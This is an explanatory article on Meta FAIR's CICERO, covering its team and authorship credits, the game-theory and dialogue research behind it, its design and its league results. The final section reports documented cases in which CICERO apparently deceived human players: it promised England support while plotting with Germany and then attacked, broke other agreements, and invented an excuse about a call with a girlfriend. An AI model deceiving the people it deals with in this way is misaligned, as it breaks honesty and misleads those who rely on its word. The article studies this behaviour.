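# The Meta FAIR team that built CICERO, the Diplomacy-playing AI

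## What was CICERO, and who was on the team?

CICERO is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It was built by 26 people at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR, earlier called Facebook AI Research). Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, alongside a paper in the journal *Science*. It was the first program to play the game at human level with negotiation included. The team included game theorists, language researchers, engineers, managers and a three-time Diplomacy world champion. Outsiders have often misunderstood who did what, partly because of how the paper lists its authors.

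### The game and the program

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954. Each player runs one of the powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Players need one centre for each army or fleet they maintain, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. On a normal turn, a unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. The game uses no dice. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player acting alone makes little progress and needs a neighbour's support. Before each spring and autumn turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and no agreement is binding. Players call it a stab when someone attacks an ally after promising not to.

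CICERO played full-press Diplomacy, in which players can talk freely. In no-press Diplomacy, they cannot communicate and only submit orders. Alexander H. Miller, one of the CICERO team's two managers, explained the term "press" in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023). He said people used to play by post, and their messages passed for press releases from the warring countries. Miller also pointed out that even without messages, two neighbours can form an alliance of sorts by moving their pieces away from each other, though each has to guess how long it will last.

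CICERO played full-press Diplomacy, in which players can negotiate with each other. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as a language model steered by a planning program. The planner predicted what the other players would do and picked moves for CICERO and for whichever player it was addressing. The language model then wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed bad messages.

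### The forty games

The team tested CICERO against people who did not know it was playing. From 19 August to 13 October 2022 it played 40 games against 82 different opponents in a league on webDiplomacy.net, a hobbyist site for online play. The site hid usernames during games, so each player appeared only as a country, such as France or Turkey. Users knew in general terms that the site took part in AI research, but the team told nobody that CICERO was in the league until the research was over. One reason was that some players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the program in order to attack it.

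The scores take a little explaining. The league stopped every game at the end of the game-year 1908. If nobody had won outright by then, the players shared the points in proportion to the squares of their supply centres:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j^2}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds. A player with 12 centres, whose six rivals hold 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0, gets 144/276 of the points, or 52%, with only 35% of the centres. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each over many games.

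CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points and its opponents 12.4%, which is the basis for the phrase "more than double" in Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022). The second figure follows from the first, because the six opponents divided the remaining 74.2%. An even share of 14.3% may be a fairer yardstick. By that measure, CICERO did about 1.8 times as well as an average player would, which is still a wide margin to sustain over 40 games.

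CICERO's rank depends on which players are counted. By raw average it came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than once it came fourth, which is the "top 10%" that Meta advertised. Among the 19 who played five or more games it came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. This last comparison seems the best measure of skill, because one good game has less effect on an average over at least five. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league.

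In a Reddit Q&A on 8 December 2022, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, Miller said the league included both newcomers and players with good records in other tournaments. He told SuperDataScience that CICERO was "nowhere near superhuman". The games were also fast, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Emily Dinan, a researcher on the team, said in the Reddit session that they had first aimed at games with 24-hour turns but gave up on that because a single game can last for months. People write longer messages in slow games and have time to question a strange one, so CICERO might well have done worse there. CICERO's score also doesn't measure its negotiation separately from its tactics. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues credit CICERO with better strategy than human players and ask how well it communicates.

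### The roster

Bakhtin and colleagues end their paper with a contribution statement that puts each of the 26 authors in one of four groups. All 26 list Meta AI as an affiliation, and the table also shows any university affiliations.

| Contribution | Members |
|---|---|
| Algorithms, code and experiments (19) | Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown, Emily Dinan, Gabriele Farina, Colin Flaherty, Daniel Fried (Carnegie Mellon), Jonathan Gray, Hengyuan Hu (Stanford), Athul Paul Jacob (MIT), Mojtaba Komeili, Minae Kwon (Stanford), Adam Lerer, Mike Lewis, Adithya Renduchintala, Stephen Roller, Weiyan Shi (Columbia), Alexander Wei (Berkeley), David Wu, Hugh Zhang (Harvard) |
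| Diplomacy expertise and data annotation (3) | Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath, Markus Zijlstra |
| Data collection (2) | Sasha Mitts, Dirk Rowe |
| Management of the research team (2) | Alexander H. Miller, Joe Spisak |

All seven authors with university affiliations worked on the algorithms, code and experiments. Goff is the Diplomacy world champion. Miller told SuperDataScience that his job was to keep the project running smoothly. He said he made sure people knew what their colleagues were doing and got the help they needed, and before the launch he worked with the marketing, communications and video staff. At the same time, he was supporting a second project on automated theorem proving.

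Fifteen of the 26 also wrote the paper. They are Miller and all 19 members of the largest group except Hu, Komeili, Kwon, Roller and Zhang.

### How to read the byline

In many sciences the first name on a paper belongs to whoever did most of the work, and the last to the head of the laboratory. Neither holds here. The names run alphabetically from Bakhtin to Zijlstra, as the contribution statement makes explicit. Scholars who cite the paper as "Bakhtin et al." are following a habit of citation, and the habit makes Bakhtin look like the leader for no better reason than the spelling of his surname. (It is no evidence that he did little, either. He belongs to the largest group and to the equal contributors.)

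The team tried to prevent this by putting a collective name, the Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, above the individual names in the byline. They explain in a footnote that the team consists of all the listed authors, with "no additional authors or collaborators". The reference at the foot of each page adds "et al." to the team's name, although that name already covers every author. Farina's own website lists *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) under the team's name alone.

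A double dagger in the byline marks 14 people who "contributed equally": Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan, Flaherty, Gray, Hu, Jacob, Lerer, Lewis, Miller, Renduchintala, Shi, Wu and Zhang. Miller was a manager, and the other 13 worked on the algorithms, code and experiments. The mark probably means that these 14 made the main contributions, though the footnote gives no criterion. The criterion was evidently not writing the paper, because Hu and Zhang did not help write it, and Farina, Fried and Wei did but lack the mark.

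An asterisk marks the four corresponding authors, Brown, Dinan, Lerer and Lewis, who take readers' questions. The role is often a sign of seniority, but it does not make anyone the sole leader. The choice of these four looks deliberate, with two people for the game-playing half of the project and two for the dialogue half. In earlier work that the paper cites, Brown and Lerer are authors on game-playing programs, and Dinan and Lewis are authors on dialogue.

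### What the credits leave out

The contribution statement covers 19 people with a single phrase, so it doesn't show who wrote which component. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues list eleven kinds of model that they used to build or run CICERO, but they don't name who worked on each one. The list includes a model that generated the dialogue, another that decided whether to send a player any more messages, and an ensemble of 16 classifiers that caught nonsense.

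The statement also gives no dates, and people worked on the project for different lengths of time. Miller estimated in March 2023 that the project had started about three and a half years earlier and that he had been on it for only the last couple of years. He said the team began with game theorists and then recruited language researchers, but acknowledged that he was partly inferring the early history.

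The team's public appearances give some evidence of who worked on what, although a member could explain a part of CICERO without having built it. On the project's website, Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Lewis talks about the dialogue, while Brown and Bakhtin explain how the program combined strategic reasoning with language. Dinan spoke about the language side of the work in *Building a dialogue agent for Diplomacy*, an invited workshop talk in 2023. The answers in the Reddit session carry the initials of eight members.

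CICERO was the work of a team. People who credit one person usually name Noam Brown, who was already known for programs that beat professionals at poker. Conviction's podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* says he "co-created" CICERO. That is accurate, but his is the only name in the title, so a listener could easily think he built it alone. Brown's part was certainly large, and Miller recalled that the project began when Brown "and some others" were looking for something harder than poker. But Lerer wrote on Reddit of the time "when we initiated Diplomacy", so Brown was not alone even at the start, and the paper marks his name the same way as those of Dinan, Lerer and Lewis.

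Credit tends to go to whoever is being interviewed. The notes for Miller's episode of SuperDataScience describe it as an account of how "he and his team" created CICERO, but Miller explained in the episode that others had worked on it longer and harder than he had.

### Help from outside the team

The footnote about "no additional authors or collaborators" establishes who counts as an author, but it doesn't mean the 26 authors worked without help. In its announcement, Meta AI thanked 60 people by name: 25 of the authors (Kwon is missing, with no reason given) and 35 others, whose jobs are not given. Some of the others were presumably among the launch staff Miller mentioned.

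In the paper's shorter acknowledgements, the team thanks J. Andreas, N. Goyal, P. Paquette, K. Shuster and S. Zhang for support and discussions, and J. Weston for comments on early drafts. CICERO also drew on earlier work by two of these people. Paquette and colleagues published the first Diplomacy program based on neural learning, a no-press player, in 2019, and Shuster and colleagues introduced the language model that the team started from. Meta provided all the funding.

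Kestas Kuliukas of webDiplomacy, who is listed first in the acknowledgements, gave the team access to the site's records. Meta licensed data on 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages between players. Before handing over the data, the site removed account holders' identities and ran an automated redaction of personal information. CICERO learned from these games how people talk and move in Diplomacy, and it is hard to see how the team could have built it without them.

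In return, FAIR was paying a firm called Codazen to modernise the site, Kuliukas told players in a post on webDiplomacy. He said volunteers had left it in "a mid-2000s state". The plans included point-and-click orders, a better layout for phones and a more responsive chat window, all under the site's existing open-source licence.

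## How were game-theory and dialogue research combined?

CICERO grew out of two lines of research at FAIR, one that produced a series of programs for no-press Diplomacy and another on dialogue. Before the team combined them, programs in both lines that learned by self-play had drifted away from how people play and talk.

### From poker to Diplomacy

Before working on Diplomacy, Noam Brown built two poker AIs with Tuomas Sandholm. Libratus beat professionals at the two-player game, and Pluribus played against several opponents at once. Miller estimated that the Diplomacy project began in the second half of 2019, and he told SuperDataScience that its founders thought it might take ten years.

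In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Part of the difficulty was that this guarantee, which was behind the earlier successes, doesn't hold in Diplomacy, where seven players need each other's help.

The first program, SearchBot, used a technique from poker. Jonathan Gray and Adam Lerer built it with Anton Bakhtin and Brown, and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes how it worked. SearchBot started from a policy learned from 46,148 human games. On each turn it took the most likely sets of orders for every player, usually five for each unit the player had, and simulated the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation it calculated how much better each option would have done than the player's current mix of options,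 and it shifted probability towards those that would have done better. This procedure, called regret matching, tends towards an equilibrium, a set of policies where no player gains by changing only their own. To value the position after the turn, SearchBot assumed that everyone would go on playing like the humans in its data.

SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% over 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, where an average player would get 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Most of its strength seems to come from the search. When the top two finishers at the 2017 world championship each played against six copies of a program to look for weaknesses, they averaged 22.5% against the imitation policy alone and 5.7% against SearchBot.

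### Why DORA did poorly among human-like players

SearchBot still relied on human games to learn which moves were sensible. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, David Wu, Lerer and Brown trained their program, DORA, purely by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, so one network proposed a short list. DORA then computed an equilibrium among the proposals and trained the network towards it. To find moves that the network had missed, DORA took a promising set of orders, changed the orders of units near one spot on the map, and added the best variant to the list if it improved on the current equilibrium.

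DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top players after a correction for luck, and 87% before the correction, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

The seven-player results were very different. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, less than an even share. But one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA can't simply have been a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues think that the game has many equilibria and that DORA had found one that people don't use. For example, if two neighbours want to take a region together, one has to attack and the other to support, and the support counts only if it matches the attacker's order exactly. Either player can take either role, as long as both expect the same thing. Six copies of DORA follow the same conventions,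 but a DORA among human-like players ends up supporting moves that nobody makes. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible, and each scored under 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other. This problem doesn't arise in the two-player game because there is nobody to coordinate with.

Miller told SuperDataScience that a self-play program may attack on all sides, or betray an ally at the first opportunity, because copies of itself don't hold grudges. He said a person who has been betrayed may spend the rest of the game trying to make the traitor lose. That looks irrational within a single game, but over many games it makes people careful about betraying each other.

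### piKL: planning while staying close to human play

The team let the program plan but penalised it for straying from human behaviour. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called piKL. Brown started the project, and Athul Paul Jacob was the main researcher for the algorithm used in Diplomacy. Gabriele Farina did the most to formulate it and handled the theory. Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, led the work on chess and Go, and Hengyuan Hu extended the idea to the cooperative card game Hanabi.

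piKL assumes that each player $i$ wants to maximise

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected value of the player's policy $\pi_i$ given everyone else's policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, learned by imitating human games. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. In the form that CICERO used, each step of the algorithm gives an action $a$ a probability of

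$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's value against the current predictions for the other players. The algorithm averages the result into its running prediction, does the same for every player and repeats.

In a made-up example of one step, an ally can keep its word (anchor probability 0.8, value 0.5) or attack (anchor probability 0.2, value 0.6). At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are $0.8 \times e^{5} \approx 118.7$ for keeping its word and $0.2 \times e^{6} \approx 80.7$ for attacking, so the predicted chance of an attack is 80.7/199.4, or about 40%. At $\lambda = 1$, it is about 22%, close to the anchor's 20%. At $\lambda = 0.03$, it is about 88%, because the small gain from attacking now outweighs the anchor's higher probability for keeping its word.

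Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted moves in 226 human no-press games. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it was about as accurate as pure imitation, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy in play. DORA's predictions matched only 29.1% of the human orders. In chess and Go, adding a little planning made the predictions more accurate. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. This makes sense if strong players plan ahead in ways that pure imitation partly misses. In Diplomacy the team found no clear gain in accuracy, so piKL's advantage there was that it played better while predicting human moves about as well.

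### Diplodocus

The first version of piKL changed only how a program planned during a game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the same penalty to self-play training, so its program, Diplodocus, practised against opponents that played in a fairly human way. It also replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range of values. Diplodocus modelled the other players as a mixture of types, some closer to human habit and some more calculating, and used a low $\lambda$ for its own moves.

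The test was a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd, which confirms the earlier evidence from games against SearchBot. The margin of error for each Diplodocus version is about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that either was better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

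Players knew that every game included a program. Miller recalled on SuperDataScience that people could recognise an early version by its slightly awkward moves, so the team made it keep closer to human play. After that, he said, the best human in the tournament could identify the program only by looking for the player who was doing best.

Nine of CICERO's 26 authors had worked on at least one of the four no-press papers. Bakhtin, Brown and Lerer co-wrote all four, and the other six were Farina, Gray, Hu, Jacob, Miller and Wu. Although Miller was a manager, the Diplodocus paper credits him mainly with work on experiments.

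### Negotiation and language models

Mike Lewis had worked on negotiation at FAIR before the Diplomacy project. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, and neither got anything if they failed to agree. A model trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluently but bargained badly because it compromised too easily.

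The researchers tried two remedies, self-play and planning. In self-play, the model practised negotiating and learned from its scores. When both sides kept learning, their language drifted away from human language, so the team froze one side and regularly mixed in more training on human conversations. In planning, the model drafted ten messages before replying, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

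Against people, the imitation model averaged 4.7 points to its partner's 5.8. With both remedies it averaged 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57.2% of conversations, down from 76.5%. Bargaining harder but leaving with nothing more often would hurt a player in Diplomacy, where players have to keep allies for several turns.

Miller described another weakness to SuperDataScience, crediting the observation to Lewis's papers. If someone thanked a negotiating model for a deal it hadn't agreed to, the model would often behave as if it had. People say thank you after an agreement, and the model had learned that pattern without having any position of its own to defend.

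Lewis was also first author on BART, a language model trained to restore text that had been partly damaged or hidden. CICERO's dialogue model began as R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, and the team used BART itself to predict moves from conversations and to build filters.

Miller's background was in dialogue too. He joined FAIR from university as an engineer and worked on language and question answering. Jacob had already worked across game theory and dialogue. The CICERO paper cites work he published with Lewis and Jacob Andreas in 2021 on how the language of self-taught programs drifts.

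### How the team grew

Miller told SuperDataScience that the early team had game theorists who could devise ways of finding equilibria, and that it needed strong engineers to run them at scale. It had no substantial expertise in language modelling, so it brought in research scientists and an engineer who had that expertise and gave them time to work on that part of the problem. Then the project added more of both.

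Miller said the team worked on full-press Diplomacy alongside the no-press programs, and by the no-press tournament in early 2022 it was already making progress on getting models to generate precise statements about the board. This helps explain how CICERO could enter its league that August.

### The join, step by step

A language model trained on Diplomacy messages produces text that sounds like Diplomacy, but Miller said it would propose things like convoying a fleet, which the rules don't allow. The team's solution was to leave the choice of moves to the planner. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the process in the CICERO paper:

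1. **Predict.** For each other player, CICERO computed an anchor policy from the board, the recent moves and its own conversation with that player. It then ran piKL to predict what the player would do. It handled players one at a time because conversations were private, and an enemy wouldn't know what CICERO had arranged with an ally.
2. **Plan.** It sampled 1,000 combinations of the others' moves, weighted them to allow for deals it couldn't see, and chose its own best response.
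3. **Form an intent.** The intent paired CICERO's planned move with a move for the player it was addressing. CICERO considered moves that the player might plausibly make and picked the one that helped CICERO most.
4. **Write.** The dialogue model generated candidate messages from the intent, the conversations so far and the state of the game.
5. **Filter.** Other models threw out bad candidates, and CICERO sent one of the survivors or nothing.

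CICERO recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, so conversation also changed the plan. In one example, CICERO is France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and keeps its defences. If England agrees but also asks France to move two armies off the coast, CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies, because the planner finds that moving them would leave France too exposed.

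CICERO used piKL with $\lambda = 0.003$ to choose its own move, a lower value than it used to predict other players' moves. With the anchor probabilities from the worked example, the anchor would decide CICERO's own choice only if the two values were within about 0.004 of each other. Human habit therefore strongly influenced CICERO's predictions of others but had much less effect on its own moves.

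Simulating whole conversations in millions of self-play turns would have taken far too much computation, so the team trained the value model without any dialogue. Its anchor policy covered all seven players' moves jointly, and because the people in the data had talked to each other, the patterns in their moves already reflected the effects of conversation.

### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

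The webDiplomacy records contain messages and moves, but not what a player intended when writing a message. The moves at the end of the turn are a poor substitute, because the player may have been lying or changed plans later. The team therefore trained a separate model to predict the intent behind each message.

To reduce the effect of lies, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They judged this by how likely the other player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. To deal with changes of plan, they showed the model the conversation only up to the message in question, then added two invented messages in which both players said "I've entered those orders". On a small hand-labelled test, the guessed moves matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

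The team then compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. Two expert players rated the messages before any filtering. Bakhtin and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Especially high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With the state of the game | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
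| With the state of the game and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Of the 126 messages from each model, 96 fitted the plan with the plain model, 105 when the model was also shown the state of the game, and 117 when it was given intents as well. Intents account for a bit more than half of the improvement. They added little to consistency with the board, which improved mostly because the model was shown the state of the game. The raters had co-written the paper and had picked the situations for being interesting, though they didn't know which model had written which message. The results are good evidence that intents gave the planner some control over the dialogue, but the exact figures might not hold for ordinary positions.

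Even with intents, about one message in fourteen contradicted the plan, so CICERO's messages also went through filters. Classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test of 362 messages. A second filter, which looked for messages that made the intended moves less likely, caught 65% of the mismatches in its test but rejected 24% of all messages. A third estimated how a message would affect CICERO's prospects, mainly to stop it from telling an enemy where it was about to attack. Experts preferred the messages this filter accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time, somewhat better than chance. Some odd messages still got through. Miller recalled that when a player asked why CICERO had gone quiet, it answered that it had been on a call with its girlfriend.

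Connecting the planner to the dialogue model through intents also limited what CICERO could do with language. An intent could contain only moves, so the planner couldn't direct CICERO to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal information at the right moment. The planner accounted for a conversation's effect only on the current turn, not on relationships later in the game.

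## What did the Diplomacy experts contribute, and how honest was CICERO?

Three of CICERO's authors, Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, worked on it as Diplomacy players rather than AI researchers. Goff, a three-time world champion, has a career outside AI. Gray and colleagues thanked him for expert commentary in their 2020 paper on SearchBot, and by 2022 he was an author. The experts' judgements shaped what CICERO wrote and which messages its filters stopped, but whether other players could believe it remained in question. Critics later found games in which CICERO promised a player support and then attacked.

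### Labels, openings and test games

Much of the labelling was for the nonsense filter. Experts read messages from 11 games CICERO played against people during development and marked each message as sensible or not. The team used 1,448 of these messages to tune the filter and kept 362 to evaluate it. The filter's 83% catch rate comes from those 362 messages, of which only 96 were nonsense, so it caught about 80 and missed about 16. The experts later labelled another 1,457 messages from ten league games played before the final CICERO entered.

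The labels also show that the filter blocked many sensible messages. At the settings the team chose, it blocked 90% of the nonsense in the tuning set but 63% of all messages, so it discarded nearly two sensible messages for each nonsensical one. This was probably worthwhile, since a nonsensical message could lose CICERO an ally and CICERO could always generate another candidate.

There is less evidence for the other two filters. The team tested the filter for messages that contradicted CICERO's plan on 1,013 labelled messages, only 20 of which were contradictions. It caught 13 of them (65%), and the team had tuned it on the same set. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games concluded that most of the messages it removed were bad dialogue or "generic waffle" anyway, though not clearly inconsistent. The 62% preference for messages accepted by the filter against strategic blunders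 comes from 127 scenarios and excludes pairs where the experts had no preference.

Diplomacy experts also wrote example opening messages. A new game has no earlier conversation to set the tone, so the team inserted two of these openings, addressed to other players, into the message history given to the dialogue model. The model then imitated their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, the judges preferred the message generated with these examples 73% of the time.

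Authors also played test games against CICERO, and some of its mistakes appeared in those games. In one game CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. The author playing Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!"

Bakhtin and colleagues don't name the people who did the labelling. But the two experts who rated the three versions of the dialogue model were co-authors, so they were very likely two of Goff, Konath and Zijlstra. Elsewhere the team refers only to "experts" or "annotators".

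### Why the team wanted an honest program

Goff believes top players avoid lying. In a video on Meta AI's gameplay page, he and Adam Lerer discuss honesty as one of CICERO's strengths. The Diplomacy writer Conor Kostick objects that a game without betrayal isn't real Diplomacy.

These views are closer than they sound, because a player can avoid lying and still attack an ally. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deliberately deceive people without saying anything untrue. *We Need to Talk About Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless", which allows for occasional attacks on allies.

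Lerer attributed the honest design to a limitation in CICERO's planner, not to Goff's style of play. The planner ignored relationships beyond the current turn, so it would have factored in the immediate gain from a lie but not the resulting loss of trust. If CICERO had been free to lie, it would probably have lied far too often.

Honesty was also useful in practice, because two players can coordinate an attack only if each knows what the other will really do. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as a reason for basing messages on the move CICERO intended to play. They recognised the danger of telling an enemy about an attack, and compared it to announcing "Rock" in Rock-Paper-Scissors. With the filter against strategic blunders, CICERO could in principle keep a plan to itself, but it couldn't claim to have a different one.

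The team's simulated games don't show that intents and filters made CICERO stronger. Against six programs that imitated human players, CICERO averaged 32.0% with them and 35.5% without them. Against six copies of the normal CICERO, the version without them scored 14.5%, almost exactly an even share. But the games were a poor test of honesty, because the imitation programs responded mainly to how many messages they received and hardly at all to their content, while people who catch a lie may react very differently.

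### What the design could and couldn't prevent

In their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis went further in a tweet, writing that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" because its messages matched the actions it was planning at the time. He added that it sometimes changed its plans.

CICERO might send a message that was false at the time, send a true one and then change its plan, or make a promise it already planned to break. Lewis acknowledged that CICERO changed its plans but denied that it planned betrayals.

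Some messages were certainly false when CICERO sent them. The dialogue model sometimes contradicted CICERO's plan, and the filter didn't catch every case. There were even fewer safeguards against false statements about anything other than moves. CICERO gave a call with its girlfriend as an excuse after its servers had been down for ten minutes. The team knew that the model invented such details because people in the training games often chatted about their lives. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but many others remained.

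CICERO was designed to replan after every message, so its plans could change. No rule made it warn an ally about a change, and it had only a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had said. Its promises about later turns were even weaker, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn and a model that imitated human players filled in the rest of the intent. CICERO therefore had no long-term plan to keep any lasting alliance it offered.

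### The transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) made the main challenge to the team's account in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that had learned to deceive. The journal *Patterns* published the final version in May 2024. *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own, as long as its behaviour fits this pattern.

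In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to act against England. It then promised to support England in moving from the North Sea to Belgium, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. At the end of the turn, it attacked England in Belgium. Their preprint had described the promise as an offer to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. The final version makes a stronger case because it includes the move that broke the promise.

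Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany. They also describe broken agreements that look more like changes of plan. CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray it.

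*We Need to Talk About Cicero* considers whether repeated changes of plan could explain even the main example. CICERO might have planned to attack England, then to help, then to attack again, with each message true when it was sent. The essay accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since England is misled either way. CICERO's message to Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him" is especially hard to excuse, because it revealed England's mistake to the player who could benefit from it.

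The paper's supplement makes the charitable explanation more plausible. To keep up with fast games, the team gave each conversation its own machine and used another to update CICERO's orders. The machines worked independently, so a new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be slightly out of date as a result. CICERO may therefore have been writing to England and Germany from two different plans. The messages and moves don't establish whether this happened in the disputed game, because they don't include the plan behind each message.

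The example is deception by Park and colleagues' definition if it belongs to a regular pattern, and England had good reason to feel deceived either way. It also shows that telling the public CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" was misleading, whatever the planner was doing. But a few examples can't refute the claim that CICERO was "largely" honest. Park and colleagues write that it "systematically betrayed its allies", but they don't count how many promises it kept.

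They also misdescribe one of the honesty measures when they write that the team trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data. The team used that subset to train the model that guessed what human players had intended. The dialogue model learned from the full set of conversations, including the lies. Each message was paired with an intent that fitted its words, so even a human lie could teach the model to write messages that matched its own plan.

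Meta didn't dispute the findings. It told Agence France-Presse that CICERO was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the research in its products (Taipei Times, 2024).

### How often CICERO broke its word

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the remaining places. CICERO won 20 of the games. The researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages, then compared those moves with the orders players submitted. To measure persuasion, they recorded everyone's planned moves before the negotiations and checked whether a player switched to a move someone else had suggested.

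| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

CICERO broke its word less often per message than human players, but it wrote about twice as many messages per game. The averages per player were nearly equal, at 1.3 broken commitments per game for CICERO and 1.4 for the humans. Many messages contain no promise, so neither figure measures how likely CICERO was to keep a particular promise.

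The detection of broken commitments was also rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a false promise of an alliance. It also counted every unannounced change of plan as a broken commitment, so it couldn't distinguish honest changes of mind from planned betrayals.

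The human players also marked their own lies, which made up 318 of 7,395 messages, or 4.3%. By that measure, people were "largely honest" too. The phrase is probably true of CICERO, but it doesn't distinguish it from the people it played against.

Players nevertheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They weren't good at detecting lies, though, and spotted only five of those that humans told each other. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, thought CICERO's strength was choosing moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he said it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

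### Opponents who didn't know

Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players that they would face an AI. Meta's team had not told its league opponents, partly because it expected them to try to identify the AI. The team also wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human.

The later games suggest that people do treat a program differently when they know about it. Players told CICERO 273 deliberate lies and each other 45, but they also wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. About 5% of their messages to CICERO were lies, compared with 2% of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent, which makes the gap look sixfold. The researchers suggest that players thought CICERO wouldn't hold a grudge.

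Players also found CICERO much more easily when they knew an AI was playing. By the end of a game, their guesses about who was CICERO scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and even first-time opponents scored 0.77. In Meta's league, no player's messages during a game suggested that they thought they were playing an AI. One player said after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread.

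When the team finally told the participants about CICERO, it asked for their consent to publish their conversations and gave them ways to contact the team. Players could refuse publication but had no chance to refuse the experiment itself. The website's community seems to have taken it well. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* describes the community as "extremely receptive" to the researchers.

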